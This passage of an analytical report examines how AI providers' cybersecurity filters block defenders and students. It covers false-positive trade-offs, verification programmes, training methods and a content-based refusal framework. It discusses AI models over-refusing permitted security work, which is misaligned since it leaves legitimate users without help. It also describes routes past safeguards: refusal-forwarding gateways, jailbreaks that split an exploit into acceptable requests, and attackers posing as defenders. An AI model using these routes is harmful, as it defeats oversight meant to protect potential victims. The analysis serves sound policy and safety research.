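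Talos acknowledges that the penalty was once worth accepting because commercial models were far ahead. It argues that open-weight models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning, while the newest commercial models have tighter safeguards. The best evidence for this is that GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, reportedly matched Opus 4.8. When Fable 5 falls back to Opus 4.8, a defender may therefore gain little over a model she could download, though she still benefits from Fable 5 on the requests it answers itself.

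Talos's proposed remedy is for organisations to control their own safeguards. They could run a model on their own hardware, rent a platform that adds no filters, or install a gateway that detects refusals and forwards the refused prompts to an unrestricted model. An industry could also pay for a shared model, though its members would have to agree on the rules. All of these options require money or skilled labour, and Talos acknowledges that buying the processors alone can take months.

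Talos gives no figure for the penalty, so its argument rests largely on a single incident. It advises organisations to measure their own refusal rates, which is good advice. Cisco also has an interest in the outcome, because it has released its own open-weight models for finding vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

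Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, went further than his company's disclosure, writing on X that all defenders need more powerful models "without restrictions, especially open ones". He told Forlini (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026) that responders cannot have their tools refusing to examine malicious code, or their accounts flagged, during an attack. Delangue's business depends on open models, and he had already opposed American restrictions on them. Four days after the disclosure, *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide to running open models for defence, was on Hugging Face's site. These interests do not make the company's account false, and the company made its account easier for Anthropic to dispute by naming the models.

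David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, used the case to argue that safeguards make American companies less competitive. In the same series of posts, he accused the leading closed-model laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source rivals. He was writing while the administration was considering a ban on open-source models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*. The blocked investigation supported a position he already held, but it does not show that removing the safeguards would help defenders more than attackers.

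There are reasons to doubt that it would. Reuters reporters Soni and Singh note that attackers in recent breaches tricked models by presenting the work as defensive. The Next Web points out that a laboratory can repair a closed model after someone bypasses its safeguards, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. Even *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a newsletter essay prompted by the Hugging Face refusal, accepts that models should refuse clearly criminal requests.

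Diana Kelley, head of security at the AI security company Noma, said in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that the problem was that incident responders had no verified route. Her claim is too broad, because OpenAI and Anthropic both had verification programmes by then. But verification may be too slow to help during an attack. Helton's approval took a few days, and the attack on Hugging Face lasted about four.

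OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, but the refusals that Hugging Face later described had come from Anthropic's models. Anthropic did not immediately answer when Soni and Singh asked whether its safeguards were hindering security work. By the autumn, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* listed triaging security alerts among the tasks open to every user. An unverified responder could therefore get help deciding which alert to investigate, but a classifier might still block her questions about the malicious file that caused it.

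## Why providers block some harmless requests, and how they set the threshold

Anthropic blocks some probably harmless requests because it expects a missed attack to do far more damage than an unnecessary block. OpenAI publishes less about where it sets its threshold, but it also filters security requests to its strongest models. Whether this caution is reasonable depends on how much the model adds to what an attacker could do without it, and on how many harmless requests the filter stops for each harmful one.

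### The case for a cautious filter

Recent models can do much of a skilled attacker's work. One of Anthropic's tests uses 50 groups of crashes from an old version of the Firefox browser. The model must turn a crash into an exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, and Opus 5 succeeded in 131. The test leaves out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines damage, so these exploits alone would not have taken over a computer.

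OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working exploits (InfoQ, *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity*, 2026). OpenAI rated the model "Critical", the highest level in its framework for rating dangerous abilities. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that the Hugging Face break-in had made the company especially cautious about the release.

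Attackers have already misused weaker models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including some in health care and the emergency services, and to decide how much ransom to demand. That November it described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code against about 30 targets and broke into a few, and Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Both accounts come from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used. They are good evidence that misuse happens, but they do not show how much of the damage a stricter filter would have prevented, since the attackers might have turned to other tools.

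Anthropic also argues that a cautious filter lets it release a strong model sooner. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview, the first model of this class, only to a limited group of defenders and infrastructure companies. Two months later it offered Fable 5 to everyone. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it estimated that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

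Fallback strengthens this argument. If the filter sends a student's question to Opus 4.8, she gets the answer she would have got if Anthropic had delayed Fable 5. Everyone whose work doesn't trigger a filter gets the better model early, so hardly anyone is worse off than under a delay. The exceptions include users of software whose developers have not set up fallback.

The argument that a restriction avoids delaying a release weakens as time passes. Anthropic chose a wide margin again in September because Fable 5.1 was more capable than its predecessor. In November, five months after the first release, Fable 5.2 still blocked penetration testing and exploit generation. Avoiding a delay of a few months can justify a temporary restriction, but not one that the company renews with each new model. Justifying a lasting restriction requires a separate argument that the abilities are too dangerous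 to offer to strangers at all.

Providers can also limit what a product returns. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, which lets an attacker steer the model, and that a product that returns only a patch or a security alert is much less risky. For this reason, Anthropic offers results from Mythos through Claude Security, a code-scanning service for its enterprise customers. A patch can show a student where a flaw was, but she cannot ask follow-up questions about how an attack would have worked.

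### Whether the same help is available elsewhere

Critics of the filters reply that anyone can get the same help from a textbook, another company's model or an open-weight model. Anthropic accepts part of this objection. Its proposed scale for rating jailbreaks starts with capability gain, which is how much a successful bypass gives an attacker beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, already provide. If there is no gain, Anthropic treats the finding as informational and rates it no further. The highest score requires output that is expert-level or greatly speeds up experts' own work, and that would have severe consequences if misused.

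Anthropic devised this scale for rating jailbreaks, but the same reasoning applies to blocking ordinary requests. A textbook explanation of SQL injection gives an attacker nothing new, so blocking it protects nobody. Help that is useful only to novices also scores low on the scale, so beginners' questions should be among the first that a more precise filter allows.

For harder tasks, the answer depends on whether the model is finding a flaw or exploiting it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, an independent review of the public evidence, warns against treating the two as the same. In another of Anthropic's tests, models searched open-source programs for flaws without being told where to look, then tried to exploit what they found. Mythos 5.1 found at least a crash in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%, so the stronger model had no advantage in discovery. But Mythos 5.1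 took full control of a program's execution on 17 targets, compared with four for Opus 5. These results support Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code while still blocking exploits.

In a newer Anthropic test, however, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 already public flaws, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, a difference of about 150 flaws. Pogorelec also reports Anthropic's account of an unnamed security firm that used Mythos to look for bugs. Only Mythos found one in six of the confirmed bugs, while at least one other leading model the firm tried had found each of the rest. This supports the critics for most flaws. Their objection is weakest for the bugs that only Mythos found, because defenders using other tools would not know to fix them.

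The public availability of information is also a poor measure of how much effort an attack takes. A textbook can explain how intruders move through a network, but the reader still has to do the work at every organisation she attacks. An AI agent can do much of that work for her, which is how one criminal could extort at least 17 organisations. Capability gain therefore includes speeding up experts as well as providing new knowledge. The objection that textbooks already contain the information is strong when a student wants an explanation, but much weaker when somebody wants an agent to carry out the attack.

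A weakness of the measure is that its baseline depends on what other companies release. If every provider treated whatever its rivals allow as harmless, the least careful company would set the limit for all of them. But a provider that ignores what its rivals allow may only send users elsewhere. When Fable 5 blocks a task that an open-weight model does equally well, a determined attacker can switch to that model, while a beginner who does not know how to run it may give up.

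### The June 2026 export controls

A dispute with the US government soon tested how much capability gain matters. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of the bypass Amazon researchers had reported. The order required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

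Anthropic then checked whether other models could match the reported results. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, could also reproduce the one exploit that had been demonstrated. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work, which its filters normally blocked out of caution. It rated the capability gain at or near zero on its own scale.

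The provider trained a stricter classifier anyway, working closely with the government, and reported that the new version blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier also wrongly blocked more of ordinary programmers' routine coding and debugging requests, even though weaker models could already do what it was meant to prevent.

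Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes the added limits as a response to government concerns. Anthropic does not say that the government made the classifier a condition of lifting the controls, and its account omits the officials' side. Still, a provider that may lose permission to offer a model has a strong reason to accept more false positives, even if the blocked behaviour would barely help an attacker.

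### Training the model

In a training method that Anthropic described in 2022, the model drafts a reply, criticises it against written principles and revises it. The company then trains the model on the revised replies, and on another AI system's judgments about which of two replies follows the principles better. OpenAI has trained its reasoning models on the text of its safety rules, so they can work through the relevant rule before answering.

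This kind of training teaches a tendency rather than a fixed limit, so a provider cannot tell the model to refuse exactly 2% fewer security questions. It has to change the principles, examples or scoring, train the model again, and test for side effects on other subjects.

OpenAI changed the scoring when it introduced safe completions with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its earlier models were trained to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either answer fully or refuse. This worked badly for dual-use requests, because a harmful request in innocent words could get a complete answer while an honest student who used alarming words could be refused. Safe-completion training is based on the content of the reply rather than a guess about the user's intent. Graders score each reply for safety and for helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two scores.

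Suppose a student asks for an exploit for a practice machine. The scores below are invented to show how the method works.

| Possible reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A complete working exploit | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| A flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| An explanation of the flaw, how to detect it and how to fix it | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

The model learns to favor the explanation over the complete answer, which includes the exploit. If the graders considered the exploit safe because it worked only on a deliberately vulnerable program, the complete answer would score highest. The boundary between safe and unsafe answers therefore depends heavily on the graders' safety rules, not just on the training method.

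Safe completions should mean fewer flat refusals for learners, but they may also mean more soft refusals if the model leaves out the exploit without indicating that something is missing. OpenAI still uses the approach. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), its October update on two of its models, has a section on safe completions and another on safe completions for users under 18.

Better training cannot remove blocks that happen outside the model. In *CyberDualEval*, provider filters and fallbacks accounted for nearly all of the closed models' refusals, so they may prevent a model from giving the careful partial answer it was trained to give.

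### Filtering the traffic

Anthropic filters security requests to Fable 5.1 in two stages. First, a small detector called a probe screens all traffic using the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text. If a conversation looks related to security, a separate language model examines it, and the system combines the results of both stages to decide whether to block. This saves computing power because the second stage, which takes more computation, runs only on conversations the probe flags.

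OpenAI used a similar arrangement for GPT-5.6, according to NeuralTrust, an AI security vendor. A fast classifier flags conversations about security or biology, and a model trained to reason about safety then examines them. For two versions of GPT-5.6, another detector monitors the model's internal activations while it writes. If the detector finds signs that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply and resumes it only if it passes a further check. A student could therefore see an answer stop partway through, even though her question had passed the earlier checks. OpenAI reasons that serious harm requires a chain of successful steps, so it places barriers at several points along the chain.

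Anthropic built its classifiers using examples of forbidden security exchanges, which it altered to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and attacks generated by automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks carried out by agents because these make widespread abuse possible. This priority is sensible for preventing attacks, but little of the material resembles a student's short question.

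A classifier typically scores how likely a request is to be harmful, and the provider chooses the score at which blocking begins. Lowering this threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. A provider can change the threshold quickly, but reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better classifier.

Anthropic tried to build a better biology classifier in the summer of 2026. It rewrote the classifier's constitution, the set of rules that separates permitted from restricted content, and described harmless uses in much more detail. After consulting experts inside and outside the company, it produced new training data and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and the professional research Anthropic meant to restrict.

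### The safety margin

Attackers disguise what they want, so a filter that blocked only requests it judged more likely harmful than not would miss many attacks. Anthropic therefore also blocks requests that the filter judges probably harmless, unless they look very clearly safe. These additional blocked requests make up the safety margin.

The margin also limits what an attacker gains from a jailbreak. Many jailbreaks are narrow and shift the filter's decision only slightly. If blocking began exactly where harm begins, a slight shift would expose something harmful. With a wide margin, the same jailbreak usually reaches only material that Anthropic would have preferred to allow. The company interpreted the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June this way, including the one that led to the export controls.

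For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch. It expected the model's abilities to attract people with money and patience, and it wanted to offer the rest of those abilities widely without waiting for a more precise filter. Alongside the wider margin, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch.

Tests of the next version provide some support for this caution, because they show that a request that is harmless on its own can still form part of an attack. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, spent about 74 hours trying to get exploits for known flaws from Fable 5.1. The testers never got a complete working exploit from that model alone. In four sessions, however, they built one by combining its answers to individually acceptable requests with work from a weaker model.

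The same result also shows the limits of a wide margin. Anthropic allowed those individual requests because they were defensive or educational, and blocking all similar requests would block much of what students ask. Anthropic also expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided, so the stricter policy would have prevented little.

### A worked example

The rarer harmful requests are, the more harmless requests a wide margin flags for each harmful one it catches. Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 security requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A lenient setting catches 95% of the harmful requests and flags 1% of the harmless ones, while a strict setting catches 99% and flags 5%.

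| Result | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests caught | 950 | 990 |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 10 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,990 | 49,950 |
| Share of all blocks that are harmless | 91.3% | 98.1% |

The strict setting catches 40 more harmful requests, reducing the number missed from 50 to 10, and blocks 39,960 more harmless ones. A provider could accurately say that it cuts missed harmful requests by 80%, or that it blocks 999 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it catches. Neither description alone gives a fair picture of the choice.

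Even under the lenient setting, which lets 99% of harmless requests through, more than nine in ten blocked requests are harmless. A blocked student therefore learns very little about whether the provider would consider her request dangerous. The effect of choosing the strict setting depends on how common harmful requests are. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful, the strict setting would block 99 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one it caught. If only 100 were harmful, it would block 9,999 more. A provider that cannot estimate how common attacks are cannot know how many more harmless requests it would block for each extra attack it caught.

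Whether 999 harmless blocks are too many depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a needless fallback wastes two minutes, 999 of them waste about 33 hours. Preventing a ransomware attack on a hospital is easily worth that. But most harmful requests do not lead to a successful attack, and some attackers would succeed without the model. If only one missed request in 1,000 led to damage that the attacker could not otherwise have caused, the provider would have to weigh that damage against 33,300 wasted hours, or about 18 years of one person's full-time work. A major attack on a hospital could still outweigh that, but defacing a small website would not. Capability gain also matters, because a missed request does less harm when the attacker could easily get the same help elsewhere.

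Persistent attackers give providers a reason to choose the strict setting. If a filter misses 5% of attempts, someone who makes 20 independent attempts at the same request has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. If it misses 1%, the chance is 18%. A filter meant to stop determined attackers therefore needs a lower miss rate than one meant only for careless users, although real attempts are not independent and a provider may suspend the account before the twentieth.

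Long sessions hurt honest users in the same way. A student who makes 50 harmless security requests has a 39% chance of being blocked at least once under the lenient setting and a 92% chance under the strict one. In practice, blocks tend to cluster in particular conversations, so the share of sessions affected would be lower than these figures, but some students would be blocked repeatedly.

### What the published figures count

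Anthropic has published several figures on how often its filters intervene. Each uses a different unit or covers different traffic.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Figure | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June | Fable 5 | Less than 5% | Sessions with any fallback |
| August | Fable 5, updated | About 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks across Anthropic's products |
| September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer | Security interventions per Claude Code session |
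| November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer | All blocks in early testing, compared with Fable 5.1 |

The June figure counts correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, so it is not a false-positive rate. Besides security, it covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. It is also an average over all users, including people who asked for help with spreadsheets, so the rate for security alone could be much higher. If 2% of sessions concerned security and the filter interrupted all of them, and other subjects caused fallbacks in another 2.5% of sessions, the overall rate would be only 4.5%.

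Something close to this happened in biology. Anthropic later wrote that it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, yet the average across all sessions was still below 5%. For security, the company reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently on all of its tests of security ability, so the model performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. A low average is therefore compatible with nearly constant fallback for advanced security work. However, those tests involve finding and exploiting flaws, so they do not measure how often the filter stops a lesson on firewalls. The below-5% figure also dates from June, before Anthropic introduced a stricter classifier in July.

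The 60% cut with Fable 5.1 refers to all interventions, justified or not, and part of it came from the new permission to search source code for flaws. Suppose the classifier intervened 100 times under the old rules, including 30 times on searches that the new rules permit. Permitting those searches would reduce interventions to 70 without any gain in accuracy. The further fall to 40 could come from greater accuracy or from missing more attacks. Anthropic has not published the actual breakdown.

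Anthropic's tests suggest that at least part of the cut reflects better accuracy. Fable 5.1's classifiers got the top score on the company's collection of harmful examples, and they blocked fewer purely defensive coding sessions than Fable 5's did. Both tests relied on Anthropic's own definitions of harmful and defensive. *Claude Fable 5.1*, a post by Kelly on the software vendor Waxell's blog, instead treats the cut as lost screening that customers must now replace themselves.

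The 85% cut in biology fallbacks is less impressive than it looks, because it started from a filter that blocked almost everything on the subject. Anthropic could achieve much of it by allowing everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Professional work in virology and toxicology still triggered a fallback to Opus 5, which is a stronger model than the one that handles security requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also reported an 85% cut when Fable 5.1 came out in September. This was probably the August improvement measured against the original Fable 5, not a second cut of the same size.

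Anthropic named education among the uses that would benefit from the biology update. Its list of security improvements in Fable 5.1 covers secure coding, fixing known flaws, responding to incidents and configuring defences. Students do all of these, but coursework is not on the list, and the published figures do not separate students from professionals.

For Fable 5.2, Pogorelec gives separate figures of about 60% fewer security blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks. If those two subjects accounted for nearly all blocks, the shares can be worked out from the overall cut of 55%. Let *s* be the share of Fable 5.1's blocks that concerned security:

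0.60*s* + 0.40(1 − *s*) = 0.55

This gives *s* = 0.75, so about three quarters of the blocks concerned security. The estimate is rough because the published percentages are rounded, but security users evidently encountered most of the filtering.

The two 60% falls in security interventions can't reliably be combined to give 16 interventions for every 100 under Fable 5, because they were measured differently. The September figure counts interventions per session in Claude Code, while the November figure comes from early testing in Claude Code, Anthropic's consumer app and Cowork, another of its products. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as those on Fable 5.1. If so, the filter has become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, but we still can't infer what share of a student's harmless security questions it blocks.

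OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable false-positive or fallback figure for GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol, both of which it rates Critical for cybersecurity. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of their system card, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks declined. The change probably made the models stricter near the boundary, but without a count of the harmless requests affected, nobody outside the company can tell whether it hindered students. Security teams that need more help can apply for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* described in November as trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the limits that researchers set.

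## Judging requests by content, stated purpose or verified identity

A student who wants an exploit for a practice machine may use the same words as a criminal who wants one for a live website. To tell them apart, a provider can consider the user's stated reason, what the answer would make possible, or evidence of the user's identity. Attackers can fake some of these signals more easily than others, and some honest learners cannot supply all of them.

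### Stated purpose

Anyone, from a fifteen-year-old to a professor, can type "this is for my network security course" without proving their identity or paying for a subscription. A stated purpose may also add facts that the task does not show, such as the name of the practice machine or how much the student already understands. A model can reasonably accept the stated purpose when a wrong guess would do little harm.

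An attacker can also claim to be taking a course. Suppose, in an invented example, that 990 learners and 10 attackers ask for an exploit, and half of the learners mention a course. If half of the attackers also mention one, attackers make up 1% of the people who do, the same share as among everyone who asked. If all ten attackers mention one, their share rises to about 2%, and mentioning a course is slight evidence that the person is an attacker.

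An admission of bad intent is more informative than a claim of good intent, because honest people rarely have a reason to say they mean harm. Anthropic prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, even from users it has vetted. But a model that depends on such admissions is easy to fool. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, gave three unnamed leading models two versions of a request to search a company's cloud storage for files with names such as "password", download them and delete the activity logs. Only the opening words differed. All three models refused the version that opened with an openly malicious statement and complied with the other. They were right to refuse the first version, but they should have refused the second as well.

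Honest users may gain little by explaining their purpose. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, advises readers to tell Claude that they are defending their own project, which he expects to work better than simply asking it to "find flaws". He cites no test of this, and in the student defence competition, claims of authorisation were associated with more refusals.

### The content of the request

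Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular, propose judging a request by its technical substance. Security specialists wrote harmless, dual-use and malicious prompts and labelled them without regard to any stated intent. They then looked for pairs of prompts that had identical labels but seemed to deserve different treatment. They revised the labels until they found no more obvious examples, ending up with five dimensions.

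| Dimension | What it estimates | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | Almost none to nearly full automation |
| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do | Negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much security expertise the answer shows | Non-expert to more than ten years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the security of the user or the user's organisation | Negligible to essential |
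| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users make such a request | Extremely rare to extremely common |

The researchers illustrate the first dimension with four requests about the same private program. Checking it for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack. Scanning it for common security flaws contributes a little, and writing exploits for those flaws contributes meaningfully. If the assistant also finds vulnerable targets on the internet and runs the exploits against them, it carries out most of the attack.

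The framework estimates an answer's value to an attacker from how much it raises the chance of a successful attack and how much harm that attack would do. The increase in that chance depends on contribution and complexity together, because an answer that shows little expertise gives an attacker little more than a web search would. The framework estimates the value to defenders by combining the benefit of one answer with the number of honest people who need it. Complexity matters here too, because an expert answer lets less experienced defenders do work they could not do alone.

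The framework leaves each provider to weigh the two sides by turning the labels into a decision tree that reflects how much risk the provider will accept. Linder and colleagues give three example trees but don't recommend any. The strictest uses only risk and benefit. An AI following it would refuse even to review the settings that direct a company's web and email traffic, because the specialists rated the risk of that request as medium. The other two trees use all five dimensions.

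This approach can separate requests that older classifications treat alike. Linder and colleagues compare a request to make a script run whenever someone logs into Windows with a request to make software load whenever a Cisco network device starts. Three older frameworks for describing attacks put both at the same stage, when an intruder tries to keep access to a system. The new framework rates the Windows request as less risky, less complex and more common among honest users, who might well include students of system administration.

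The deployed models drew stranger distinctions. The three that complied with the request to steal files and delete logs refused to help collect user posts from websites that try to keep out bots. The second request was also questionable, because it involved getting around limits on automated access, but the first could do far more damage. The paper gives only a few such examples and does not report how often the researchers repeated them, so they illustrate the inconsistency but do not measure its extent.

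### A classroom request

Suppose a student uploads the source code of an online shop that her teacher made vulnerable on purpose. She asks the assistant to scan it for the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of serious weaknesses in web applications. She also asks it to write an exploit for each weakness it finds and add rules to detect the attacks.

The paper gives writing exploits as an example of a meaningful contribution. The work probably needs one to three years' experience, which is the second of the four levels of complexity. The benefit could count as significant, because the detection rules cover several kinds of attack. The risk is medium if the exploits would also work on real shops with similar mistakes. It is harder to decide how common the request is. The specialists rated scanning private code and fixing the flaws as quite common, but fewer people also ask for exploits.

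With the other four labels fixed, the paper's table of sample decisions shows how much this one matters:

| Expected frequency | Most permissive policy | Intermediate policy | Strictest policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quite common | Answer | Answer | Refuse |
| Quite uncommon | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |

Under the intermediate policy, whether the student gets an answer therefore depends on the frequency label, which Linder and colleagues call "highly subjective". Specialists judge frequency from their own careers, and someone who has spent ten years in corporate security may never have seen a request that a teacher sees every term. The researchers recommend using data on real requests instead. The risk label is also debatable. If the exploits depend on oddities in the teacher's code, the risk falls to low and even the strictest policy should allow the request.

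The labels cannot show whether the student has permission, because a criminal who had stolen a real shop's code could submit it with the same instructions and receive the same labels. The framework also leaves out what the student learns. It covers improvements to the security of a user or an organisation, and an exercise on an imaginary shop does not yet improve anyone's security. A provider that wanted to support teaching would have to add a sixth dimension or interpret defensive benefit more broadly.

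Judging each prompt separately would also miss an attack split into small, harmless-looking requests. Linder and colleagues say a provider needs other controls to catch this, such as checks across a whole conversation. Those checks could also flag students, who often work through an attack step by step because their teachers set the exercise that way.

The framework is not yet ready for practical use. Its designers labelled prompts by hand and left automatic labelling to others. They report little disagreement about contribution, but disagreed about how much expertise it takes to extract data from the file where Windows servers store scrambled account passwords. In *CyberDualEval*, pairs of experts using a simpler scale agreed only about half the time. The framework's designers did not measure whether it would reduce over-refusals.

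For learners, the best argument for judging requests by content is that it treats everyone alike. A pupil with no credentials gets the same answer as a professor, and an attacker gains nothing by lying about their purpose. A provider could also publish its decision tree so that teachers could check an exercise before the lesson. Low complexity also counts in a request's favour, which helps beginners.

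### Verified identity

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) argues for considering more than the request itself. A user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may want to repair the program or break into it. An identity check adds information from outside the conversation. A passport is harder to fake than a stated purpose, and a user who has shown one risks more by breaking the rules.

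In the invented example of 990 learners and 10 attackers, suppose an identity check keeps out nine attackers and 30% of the learners. Attackers then make up 0.14% of the people admitted, down from 1%, but 297 learners still face the ordinary restrictions. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the real figures, and a verified person can still misuse the model or lose control of an account.

OpenAI started its programme, now called Daybreak, on 5 February 2026. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program followed in mid-April, according to AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter. Incident responders therefore had routes to verified access by the time of the Hugging Face attack in July, contrary to Diana Kelley's claim. However, Anthropic's programme covered only its Opus and Sonnet models, so it would not have lifted the restrictions on Fable 5.

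Verification has become more important since then. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (6 October 2026) that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". Basic defensive tasks such as reviewing code remain open to everyone. The expansion divided the programme into three tiers, while Daybreak has two.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main work it covers | Target time for a decision |
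| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Two days |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | None |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | None given |
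| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | None given |

Both companies still judge the content of requests after checking identity. Each tier covers certain kinds of work, and both companies warn that approved users may be refused even within their tier. The student who wants an exploit for a practice machine gains less from verification than she might expect, because exploit development is limited to tiers that individuals cannot join. Defense Access covers confirming that a flaw is real, which might include writing a simple proof of concept.

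The two entry tiers differ more in the models they include. Anthropic's Defense Access covers Mythos 5.2, although subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan must buy extra credits to use it. OpenAI's Blue tier reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. An individual who passes OpenAI's checks therefore gets no extra help from its newest flagship. OpenAI says it is working to reduce refusals on the original Astra for Blue users.

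### Who can get verified access

A school pupil cannot join Daybreak as an individual, because OpenAI rejects anyone whose identity check shows an age under 18. With Anthropic, a pupil who tried to prove her honesty by verifying her identity could lose her account. Mobile ID World's *Anthropic Adds Mobile ID Verification for Claude via Persona* reports that Anthropic's help page described use by under-18s as a violation that would lead to a ban once verification revealed it.

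Universities can apply to Anthropic as organisations, and Defense Access has no default limit on users. On a Team plan, it automatically covers every member, which would suit a class on malware analysis. A class on penetration testing needs Red Team Access, whose rules are designed for professional teams. It allows up to 75 users, who must belong to the team named in the application. The organisation must control the users' devices, run background checks and limit outgoing network traffic. An in-house team must also supply evidence such as professional certificates, public research or a test report. Few undergraduate courses could meet these conditions, especially if students use their own laptops.

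Neither company's access guide describes a separate route for students or teachers, although OpenAI has said that it wants its programme to support security education. Anthropic limits ordinary use to security work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. That plausibly includes practice machines run by a university, but the guide does not mention coursework. Neither company describes a way for a teacher to register a practice machine as a permitted target, which would establish permission more directly than verifying each student's identity.

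An adult beginner can apply for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, but has to describe security work that she may not yet do. Anthropic lists security staff, open-source maintainers, bug bounty hunters and individual researchers among the intended users. It does not ask individuals for certificates, so a beginner who clearly describes her exercises might succeed. OpenAI also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which favours people with a track record. Neither company publishes an approval rate, so beginners cannot judge their chances.

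The practical requirements are also harder on beginners. Both programmes require a paid plan and an identity check. OpenAI also requires a hardware security key (a small physical device for signing in) and a stricter security setting on the account. With that setting, anyone who loses every sign-in method and all the recovery keys may lose the account permanently. These are sensible precautions for an account with extra abilities, but a beginner must accept the cost and the risk before knowing whether OpenAI will approve her.

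Independent researchers fare best among people without an employer's backing. Anthropic names them explicitly, and its standard approval covers their own bug bounty work. AppSec Santa describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon, under the earlier version of the programme. That is one person's experience, but it fits the current two-day target.

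A researcher who develops exploits needs to be part of an organisation to qualify for consideration. A testing firm can qualify if it was recently credited, in its own name, for a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and show evidence of recent work. This second route excludes capable researchers who work alone.

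Location also affects access. OpenAI says Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, but its help pages do not list them. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported about ten failed attempts to verify their identity with an identity card and a passport. The user's country, Saudi Arabia, was on OpenAI's general list of supported countries. Anthropic accepts identity documents from most countries, but its criteria for organisations include the local legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or compel access to them. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

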